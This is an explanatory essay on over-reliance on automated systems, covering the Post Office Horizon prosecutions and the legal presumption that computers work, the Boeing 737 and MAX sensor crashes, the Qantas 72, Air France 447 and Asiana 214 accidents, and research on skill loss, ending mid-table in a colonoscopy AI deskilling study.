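Misplaced trust explains only part of this. Fujitsu staff knew of faults in Horizon and could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to tell courts about known bugs. The Post Office did not share this advice with the people convicted using such evidence, and it came to light only in 2020.

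The High Court found in 2019 that the original Horizon system had not been reliable. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate the system's problems properly or disclose them to the defence.

The first volume of the final report from Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry, published in July 2025, found that senior and more junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the organisation maintained that the system's data was always accurate. The inquiry also heard that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to an online dashboard, last updated in October 2026, that tracks the inquiry's recommendations.

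Concealment is a harder problem than a shared mistake. In the formula, deference to a bad source occurs in a certain share of cases, but someone who hides a known fault can defeat every later check in the cases it affects. It makes no sense to call that person over-trusting. The term better describes the judges, juries and those managers who believed the figures. Their trust also made the concealment effective, because a court that routinely asked for the system's fault records would have been harder to mislead.

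### The presumption that computers work

Since 2000, English courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so the law has not required them to check. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how this came about. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document had been admissible only if the party using it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section.

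The presumption is rebuttable. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. But the defence needs evidence to show this, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that such evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A sub-postmaster could say that the total was wrong but could not inspect Fujitsu's error logs.

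Most computers work most of the time, but presuming that a computer worked correctly is much less reasonable when prosecutors select the cases in which something appears to have gone wrong. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software gets 99.99% of the accounts right. It will still produce 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 24, a third of the people with a shortfall are innocent. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever real thefts are also rare.

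Bringing back section 69 would not necessarily have saved the sub-postmasters. Prosecutors could often satisfy it with a signed certificate, and the Post Office could have obtained one from Fujitsu. A requirement to prove reliability helps only if the person giving the proof discloses known faults, or if somebody independent can examine the system.

### Reform in 2026

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. It proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including accounting systems and AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. This boundary is hard to draw, since a breathalyser also uses software to produce its result. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argued that the presumption undermines the presumption of innocence, especially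 when the evidence comes from AI.

In February 2026, members of the House of Lords complained that the government had still not acted. On 10 March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption. Under her amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts could still admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. They could admit other computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

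The main objection to changing the burden of proof is that it could obstruct prosecutors, because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. The previous government made this argument in 2024. Baroness Kidron replied, in remarks also published by Parallel Parliament, that evidence so widespread should not be above the law. Chakrabarti's amendment would have reduced the burden on prosecutors by exempting undisputed evidence. In the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, and said that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. The comparison suggests that stricter rules are workable, but it does not show that they catch faults like Horizon's.

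Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated that she preferred to change the rules of court. Arbuthnot said this would leave the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament, Kidron asked how a defendant without access to the system could challenge its output. In the same debate, Lord Beamish said the Post Office was opposing the first appeal involving Capture, an earlier accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks.

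The bill became law on 29 April without the amendment. Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes for ministers to discuss with the peers involved, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes*. It also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The draft aims to improve compliance with existing conditions for admitting business records and computer output. One condition concerns whether the information people entered was accurate, but checking that would not by itself expose an error inside a program like Horizon.

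The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, whose main provisions took effect on 5 October, did not change the part of the rules that the draft was meant to amend. The presumption that computers work properly remained in place.

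## How did one faulty sensor bring down airliners?

In three crashes between 2009 and 2019, a computer on a Boeing 737 acted on a false reading from one sensor while a second sensor of the same kind was working properly. Nine people died when a Turkish Airlines flight crashed near Amsterdam in 2009. Another 346 died when two aircraft of a later model, the 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The Turkish crew did not notice that their aircraft was slowing dangerously, whereas the MAX crews knew almost from take-off that something was wrong and struggled with the controls until they crashed.

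### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Schiphol airport from Istanbul. The first officer was flying. He had about 4,000 hours in the Turkish Air Force but only 44 on this type, so the captain was also instructing him, and a "safety pilot" sat behind them to observe. The Dutch Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the flight recorders in its report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

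A radio altimeter measures height by timing a radio signal's return from the ground. The 737-800 has two, one for the captain's display on the left and one for the first officer's on the right. The left one gave false readings from shortly after take-off, for reasons the investigators never found. During the descent it showed −8 feet while a landing gear warning sounded. The captain remarked "radio altimeter", and the crew continued the flight.

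The autothrottle moves the thrust levers, which control the engines. During an approach it normally holds the speed that the crew have selected. Just before touchdown it enters a mode called "retard flare", which pulls the levers back to idle. It does this when four conditions hold:

- The radio altimeter reads less than 27 feet.
- The flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed, are out by more than 12.5 degrees.
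- The autothrottle is in a mode that controls speed.
- The aircraft is not holding a selected altitude, or climbing or descending to one.

The false height met the first condition, and the crew met the second when they set the flaps for the approach. Air traffic control had kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet and lined it up only 5.5 nautical miles (10 km) from the runway. This left it about 170 feet above the glide path, the radio-guided slope down to the runway, which aircraft normally meet from below. To get down to it, the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute, which met the last condition.

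| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:24:09 | 2,000 | 175 | The aircraft lines up with the runway, above the glide path |
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | 168 | The crew select the descent; the displays show RETARD and the engines go to idle |
| 10:24:36 | | | The safety pilot says that a radio altimeter has failed, and the captain agrees |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 | 169 | The aircraft reaches the glide path |
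| 10:25:10 | 900 | 158 | The crew set the landing flaps and then select 144 knots |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | 144 | The speed starts to fall below the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | 460 | 107 | The stick shaker warns of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | 350 | | A pilot applies full thrust |
| 10:26:02 | 0 | | The aircraft hits a field 1.5 km from the runway |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The stick shaker vibrates the control columns shortly before a stall. When the shaking started, one of the pilots, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers a little more than halfway forward. The captain then took control, the first officer apparently let go of the levers, and the autothrottle pulled them back to idle. One of the pilots switched the autothrottle off three seconds after the warning began, but six more seconds passed before anyone applied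 full thrust. By then the aircraft had stalled. *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, an entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, gives Boeing's estimate that recovery from a full stall would have taken 500 to 800 feet of height.

### Seventy seconds of expected behaviour

The Board had commissioned a separate study of the crew's actions, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), which explains why the word RETARD may not have alarmed them. RETARD stands for two modes. In "retard descent", the engines go to idle so that the autopilot can follow a planned descent. This normally leads to a mode in which the autothrottle protects the speed and pilots can also move the levers. In "retard flare", the autothrottle no longer protects the speed, and it pulls the levers back if a pilot pushes them forward and lets go.

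The crew wanted to descend and slow down, which required idle thrust, so for about 70 seconds the aircraft behaved as if the autothrottle were following their settings. When the speed reached 144 knots (267 km/h), the autothrottle should have added thrust to hold it there. To notice the fault, the pilots had to see that the levers had not moved and that the word on the display had not changed. Dekker cites research showing that people find it very hard to notice when something does not happen, particularly if the machine has behaved as expected until then. The crew had made a mode error, which means they acted on a false belief about which mode the automation was in.

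The display offered an earlier clue. After the crew selected the descent, it should have shown "MCP SPD", which means the autothrottle is holding the selected speed. Dekker argues that a pilot on his 17th flight in a 737 was unlikely to have this in mind. That is a better excuse for the first officer than for the captain, who had nearly 11,000 hours on the type. Turkish Airlines required pilots to call out such mode changes, but according to SKYbrary some of its pilots only looked at them. Lacagnina (2010), in *Automation at Odds*, adds that the captain was talking to air traffic control when he should have made the callouts.

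After 10:25:23 the evidence became much clearer. The speed fell by 37 knots in 24 seconds, and the nose kept rising. At 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash. If the speed fell steadily, this was about 12 seconds before the stick shaker activated. But none of the three pilots was watching the speed. The captain was reading out the landing checklist, the first officer was answering, and the safety pilot was dealing with the cabin crew.

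### Why the right autopilot did not protect them

The right-hand autopilot was flying the aircraft using the right-hand altimeter, which was accurate. The autothrottle used the left altimeter whichever autopilot was on, and would switch to the right one only if the left altimeter's computer marked its reading as unusable. That computer marked −8 feet as normal because the value was within the altimeter's design range. A working altimeter shows between −2 and −6 feet when the aircraft is on the ground, so a small negative reading can be normal. It was clearly wrong at 2,000 feet, but this version of the autothrottle did not compare the two altimeters.

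The autothrottle and the autopilot therefore worked against each other. With the engines at idle, the speed fell. A slower wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle to produce the same lift, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. The aircraft followed the correct path to the runway as it slowed toward a stall.

Dekker found nothing in Boeing's manuals or training material for pilots about the autothrottle's dependence on the left altimeter. He suggests that the crew believed they had isolated the fault by using the right autopilot, but the evidence for this is weak. Turkish Airlines crews used the right autopilot whenever the first officer was flying, and this one had been on since the departure from Istanbul. Shortly before the descent, the crew also tried to engage the left autopilot, which seems odd if they were trying to keep the left altimeter out of the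 system. They may not have considered how the altimeter affected anything else. Dekker's criticism of the manuals still applies, because a crew that did consider this would probably have reached the wrong conclusion.

### What Boeing knew

Turkish Airlines had been complaining to Boeing about these altimeters since 2001. The airline replaced antennas and fitted gaskets to keep out moisture, but the false readings continued. Like other airlines, it treated them as a maintenance problem and did not inform its pilots.

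In June 2004 a Boeing safety board discussed two incidents from the previous year in which false height readings had put the autothrottle into retard flare, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem. It considered the fault very unlikely below 500 feet and expected pilots to notice the indications and recover in time. The Dutch Safety Board disagreed and said Boeing should have warned all users at the time. Boeing had already told airlines not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for an approach if a radio altimeter was broken before departure, but it gave pilots no such instruction for a failure in flight.

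From 2006, Boeing supplied new aircraft with software meant to keep the autothrottle out of retard flare mode if the two altimeters' readings differed by more than 20 feet. The software did not work with the autothrottles on about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed.

Boeing's confidence in pilots also rested on incomplete figures. It had reports of only 12 cases between 1999 and July 2009 in which a false height had activated retard flare. The crashed aircraft's recorder showed that it had happened on each of the two days before the accident, but neither crew had reported it. They said that the fault had not recurred on the return flight or that nobody could reproduce it on the ground. Data from ten months of flying showed 148 false heights on the aircraft in 1,143 flights. Pilots who recovered easily had little reason to report the fault, so it looked rarer than it was.

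### The pilots or the design?

The Board concluded that the false height made the autothrottle reduce thrust too soon, and that the aircraft stalled because the crew did not monitor its speed and attitude and then did not carry out the recovery properly. It also held that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet. Turkish Airlines required crews to finish the landing checklist by that height in poor visibility, and this crew had not begun it. The rule existed before the flight and was partly meant to give pilots time to watch their instruments, so this criticism does not rely on hindsight. The Board also criticised others, including Boeing, the air traffic controllers and the authorities whose rules let pilots go for years without practising recovery from a near-stall.

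Dekker saw no convincing evidence that the crew had rushed. They had lowered the landing gear early, and only the final flap setting and the checklist remained once the aircraft was on the glide path. What they saw during the approach suggested that they could still complete it. He also found that the airline's training and discipline at least matched the industry standard, so crews elsewhere could make the same mistake.

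After the crash, Boeing reminded pilots to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker objected that telling pilots to mistrust the machine and "stare harder at it" contradicted decades of research and left "a single-failure pathway in place".

Monitoring often does work. Both crews who had the fault on the preceding days switched off the autothrottle and landed safely, and so did the crews in four similar incidents after the accident. Those four had an easier task because they were already established on the glide path, where idle thrust is easier to notice. On 4 March, Boeing had also sent every 737 operator a notice about the accident. But a safeguard that often works is not good enough for a fault this common. Boeing estimated that altimeters gave false heights without a failure warning 456 times in 2008. Few of these errors would have met the other conditions for retard flare, but a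 computer that reliably compared two altimeters could have caught them without depending on the pilots. Dekker's argument for changing the design is therefore stronger than Boeing's case for a reminder, even if every criticism of the crew is fair.

### The dispute over the investigation

Dekker's study remained unpublished for more than ten years. In January 2020, a New York Times investigation reported that the Board had removed or softened criticism of Boeing at the request of an American team led by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The team included Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

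The draft report had called it "remarkable" that Boeing left some airlines without a way to get the new software. The Americans replied that nobody had identified an unacceptable risk, and the Board deleted the sentence. It also added statements written by the Americans, some nearly word for word, including further criticism of the pilots. Dekker estimated that the report included about one page of material from his 129-page study. The Board published the study the next day, according to a second Times article, *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*.

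Members of the Dutch parliament then invited those involved to explain themselves. Boeing's chief executive declined, according to *Boeing boss refuses to discuss Turkish Airlines crash with Dutch authorities* (NL Times, 2020). The NTSB also did not attend. Sledzik (2020) told the committee in *Response from NTSB* that the American advisers had provided only the information and expertise the Dutch asked for. The Dutch infrastructure minister said in a letter, published by the Tweede Kamer as *Veiligheidsbeleid Burgerluchtvaart* (2020), that she had no indication that Boeing had pressured the government. She added that the Board's former chairman had denied that anyone had influenced the Board.

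These replies do not refute the Times. The minister was answering a question about pressure on the government, while the newspaper's evidence concerned changes to the Board's own text. However, investigators routinely invite comments on drafts, and the Board printed the American comments in an appendix. The changes show that the Americans influenced the report's wording and emphasis, but not that Boeing dictated its conclusions. David Woods, who wrote about hindsight with Cook, told the Times that the crash "should have woken everybody up". He had supervised Dekker's doctorate, so he was not a neutral judge, but an anonymous senior FAA official also praised the study.

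### Lion Air 610

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and an angle-of-attack sensor's reading was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down, for up to about ten seconds at a time. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

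On 28 October 2018 engineers in Bali gave a Lion Air MAX a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the nose kept pitching down until the crew used two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor that moves the tail. They landed safely. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the crew's defect log entry was incomplete and that nobody corrected the fault. The entry mentioned disagreements between instruments but not the stick shaker or the cut-out switches, so the next crew did not know how the previous crew had stopped the nose from pitching down.

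The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air 610. The captain's stick shaker started at take-off and did not stop, and his speed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain brought it back up more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

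Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. An alert should have told the crew that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on this aircraft because Boeing had mistakenly tied it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the investigators identified nine contributing factors. They blamed maintenance and training as well as design (Euronews, 2019).

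### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines instructions for dealing with a false angle-of-attack reading that pushed the nose down. Pilots were to use the cut-out switches and then adjust the tail by hand with a wheel in the cockpit.

On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down twice before the pilots used the cut-out switches to turn off the trim motor. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The pilots apparently switched the motor back on to raise the nose, and MCAS then pushed it down again. The aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

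Investigators still disagree about how much the crew contributed. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) more than three years after the crash. The bureau named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments because the bureau had left them out of the report. It agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. French investigators also published separate comments.

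The American argument has some merit, since less thrust would have kept the speed down and made the wheel easier to turn. But the pilots had to work this out within minutes of take-off, while the stick shaker was going and their instruments disagreed. They had also followed the best-known part of Boeing's advice by disconnecting the motor, but still could not control the aircraft.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

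According to a 2019 NTSB review, Boeing expected that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the problem, correct it at once with the normal controls, and use a memorised procedure if necessary. On this basis, Boeing classed the hazard in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Its test pilots had tried out the unwanted tail movement in a simulator, but without the failed sensor that would cause it in reality, so they did not also have to deal with a stick shaker and contradictory instruments.

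A Seattle Times article from March 2019, available from The Pulitzer Prizes, described further flaws in the safety analysis that Boeing gave the FAA. The analysis put the maximum tail movement at 0.6 degrees, but the finished system could move the tail 2.5 degrees. It also did not account for repeated activations, although two full, uncorrected movements could bring the tail close to its limit of just under five degrees. The article reported that FAA managers had pressed their own engineers to delegate safety assessments to Boeing and approve them quickly. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree.

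### Who trusted what

By the test used earlier, the Turkish crew relied too much on the autothrottle. Their displays showed the falling speed, they had 24 seconds between the first drop below 144 knots and the stick shaker, and watching the speed on an approach is basic practice for any airline pilot. They had remarked that the left altimeter was faulty, so they did not trust it. Their manuals did not mention its connection to the autothrottle, and it would be unfair to blame them for missing it.

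Both MAX crews fought the automation, so neither trusted it too much. Years of automated flying may have weakened their manual skills, but that would be a different failing from over-trust.

Boeing meets all three conditions for over-trust. It had known since the 2003 incidents that one false reading could reduce a 737's engines to idle. A fatal crash later confirmed the danger, eight years before the MAX was approved in 2017. Boeing's engineers had also been comparing two altimeters since 2006, so comparing two sensors was a familiar idea.

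Boeing told the Times that the accidents "involved fundamentally different system inputs and phases of flight". Joe Sedor, who led the American team in the Dutch investigation, acknowledged that reliance on one sensor contributed to all of them but warned against reducing the accidents to that one factor. The accidents did differ, in that the automation failed to add thrust near Amsterdam but repeatedly forced the nose down on the MAX. In both designs, though, Boeing let a single reading trigger a powerful action because it expected pilots to correct any mistake.

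The FAA made much the same assumption. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, it estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It still let the aircraft keep flying, relying on instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on new software.

### Qantas 72

Flight computers that compare several sensors can still act on false data. On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending false angle-of-attack values. The flight-control computers compared values from all three units and, when they detected a sudden spike, used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the computers could act on a second spike if it arrived just as those 1.2 seconds ended. This happened twice within three minutes, and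 each time the computers pitched the nose down.

The dives injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, many because they were not wearing seat belts. Like the MAX pilots, the crew did not know why the aircraft was pitching down. But the false commands were brief, and the pilots raised the nose, diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed within an hour. The aircraft lost 650 feet in the first dive, more than the 460 feet the Turkish crew had left when their stick shaker began.

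## Can people take over when automation stops helping?

People can usually take over when automation stops helping, as the Qantas crew did after their flight computers pitched the aircraft down. But crews have also lost aircraft that could still fly normally. To take over, people have to notice that the automation is no longer doing its job, work out what state the system is in, and act, perhaps with skills they have hardly used for years. The aircraft then needs time to respond. A recovery succeeds only if

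time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the aircraft to respond < time left before harm

Two crews ran out of time to recover, for different reasons. In 2009 the pilots of Air France 447 noticed at once that their autopilot had disconnected, but one of them reacted before they understood the problem. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana 214 noticed only in the last seconds that they were flying too slowly.

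### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years after the crash. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, then reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

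The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying had about 2,900 flight hours, less than half his colleague's total. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight-control computers switched to a backup mode that lacked the usual protection against stalling.

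| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot flying takes the controls and starts to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | His colleague says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display works again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree again |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, and the stall warning soon stops |
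| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft needed only moderate corrections, mainly to keep its wings level. Instead the pilot moved his control stick almost fully from side to side and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At about 38,000 feet the aircraft began to fall. Recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down, but the pilot mostly kept pulling it up.

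The BEA found the first pull fairly easy to understand, because the disconnection had startled the pilot, who had no practical training in flying by hand at high altitude. It was less sure why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on the plane's rolling, or he may still have wanted to climb out of the cloud.

Both pilots recognised within seconds that something was wrong with the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. No message on their screens indicated that the measured speeds disagreed. The screens listed other faults and showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilot flying fear that he was going too fast. That would explain why he reduced thrust and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

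The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot then raised the nose and the warning stopped. The captain returned to the cockpit amid this confusion without having seen how it began. The BEA thought that by then only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation might have saved the aircraft.

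### What the airline and regulators had assumed

Air France, Airbus and the regulators already knew that ice crystals could block these probes. Air France fitted a newer model to the first of its aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 left Rio. But the European regulator had decided not to require the change. Crews had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, and none in the known incidents had strayed far from its flight path, so those responsible considered the risk under control.

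The BEA's study of earlier incidents gave less reason for confidence. None of the crews had used the emergency manoeuvre meant to protect them when speed readings were lost, and almost all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. The crews came through because they kept the aircraft reasonably steady. Before the Turkish Airlines crash, Boeing had been similarly reassured by pilots' recoveries after altimeter faults.

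The BEA criticised the underlying assumption that a crew would first control the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. These two safeguards depended on each other on Flight 447, where the pilot's inputs made the situation harder to understand and the crew's confusion made the aircraft harder to control. The BEA describes this as a common failure of control and diagnosis.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear, but the runway's radio glide path was out of service, so the crew had to make a visual approach.

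According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, air traffic control told the crew to keep to 180 knots until they were 5 nautical miles from the runway. The crew managed the descent badly and reached that point well above the proper path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed". In this mode the aircraft flies to the altitude set on the control panel, which was above them, so the aircraft started to climb.

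The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. As on Turkish Airlines 1951, the crew was trying to lose height, so idle thrust suited them.

Asiana required its pilots to go around, meaning climb away and try again, if their approach was not stable by 500 feet. At 500 feet the aircraft was only slightly above the right path, and its speed was 137 knots, exactly the target. But the speed was falling rapidly and the engines were still at idle. The aircraft was also descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the 700 it needed, fast enough to lose the remaining 500 feet in about 25 seconds.

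At about 200 feet the pilots realised they were too low and too slow, but they did not start a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013* puts the call to go around 1.5 seconds before impact. The engines appeared to respond normally, but the speed at impact was only 106 knots.

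### How much was over-reliance?

The investigators named several causes in each crash, and reliance on automation was only one of them.

| | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The pilot may have followed a misleading display or believed the aircraft could not stall | Reliance on automation was one reason the crew did not watch the speed |
| Training | The co-pilots had none at high altitude in manual flying or unreliable airspeed | The pilot flying had too little in visual approaches, and Asiana explained the automation poorly |
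| Fatigue | Not among the causes the BEA listed | Probably made the crew perform worse |
| Design | No clear message about the speeds, and no visual sign to confirm the stall warning | Complex links between autopilot and autothrottle, which Boeing's documents described poorly |
| Teamwork | The pilots did not tell each other what they were trying to do | Non-standard communication and weak supervision by the instructor |

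The display in the Air France case was the flight director, a pair of crossbars that show a pilot where to point the aircraft. The crossbars disappeared when the speed readings failed, then came back and at times indicated nose-up. The procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends switching them off for this reason. The BEA thought they probably influenced the pilot, although he never mentioned them. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. That would have been a mode error, because stall protection worked only in the normal flight-control mode.

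Asiana 214 is a clearer case of over-reliance. The speed was on the pilots' displays, they had time to react to it, and watching it is a basic part of landing. Boeing's poor explanation of HOLD partly excuses their misunderstanding of the autothrottle, but they could have seen that they were slowing down without understanding it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) quotes the board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, as saying the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted".

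An ordinary crew might not have responded better to Air France 447's stall warning, since crews in earlier incidents had also dismissed theirs. But those crews avoided a prolonged climb, so their example does not excuse this one. Better training and a clearer display would probably have helped the Air France crew more than a general reminder to be wary of automation, because the automation had already disconnected.

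### Which flying skills fade?

In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to find out what pilots lose when computers do most of the flying. The researchers graded the pilots on routine and non-routine scenarios flown with different amounts of automation. In some conditions the pilots steered by hand with the flight director on, while in others they had to work out what to do from the basic instruments.

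The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Casner told Inside Science that the more significant problems appeared in building and updating a mental picture, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". He and his colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively engaged while supervising the automation.

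This simulator test is useful evidence about which skills are vulnerable, but it included only 16 pilots. Because it didn't follow them through years of automated flying, it can't show how much of the weakness automation caused. Pilots who know they are being graded are also less likely to be startled than a crew whose autopilot disconnects at night over an ocean.

Fading skills only partly explain the two crashes. The Air France co-pilots had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the stall warning and had prepared their response. They had never trained for stalls at cruising altitude, where an aircraft flies much closer to the angle of attack that sets off the warning. The Asiana pilot's training in visual approaches was also inadequate. Practice may be enough to restore a lost skill, but these pilots had not fully learned the skills they needed.

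### The cost of more automation

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of automation from differences in training. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given job or took over a later stage in Wickens's sequence, which runs from filtering information to carrying out the action.

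Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score and −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and then averaged these values.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
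| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and made it harder for people to take over when it failed. The evidence that it helped is stronger. In five of the nine experiments on breakdowns, performance tended to be worse with more automation. Three found essentially no relation, and one pointed the other way. The workload result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

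The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments where the more automated system chose the action as well as analysing information. The average correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advise designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. The advice is sensible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same research group ran both, so −0.90 is weak evidence for how large the effect would be elsewhere.

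How well people recover also depends on which part of a task the machine takes over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people benefited most from automation that carried out the actions, as long as it worked normally, but those who had stopped carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well when it failed. The meta-analysis includes this experiment but records almost no correlation for it between degree of automation and performance after a failure. A single ranking from less to more automation can hide such differences.

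In most of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform in a system as complicated as a real plant. Their objection is reasonable when the goal is to calculate how often airline crews will fail. It weakens the general finding less, because a person who rarely does a task has fewer chances to keep up with what is happening.

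### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors may also become less effective without automation once they are used to it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen while the doctor looks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced one of these systems in late 2021.

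The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Once the centres had the AI system, the date of each examination determined whether the system was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma in examinations without AI during the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

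| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
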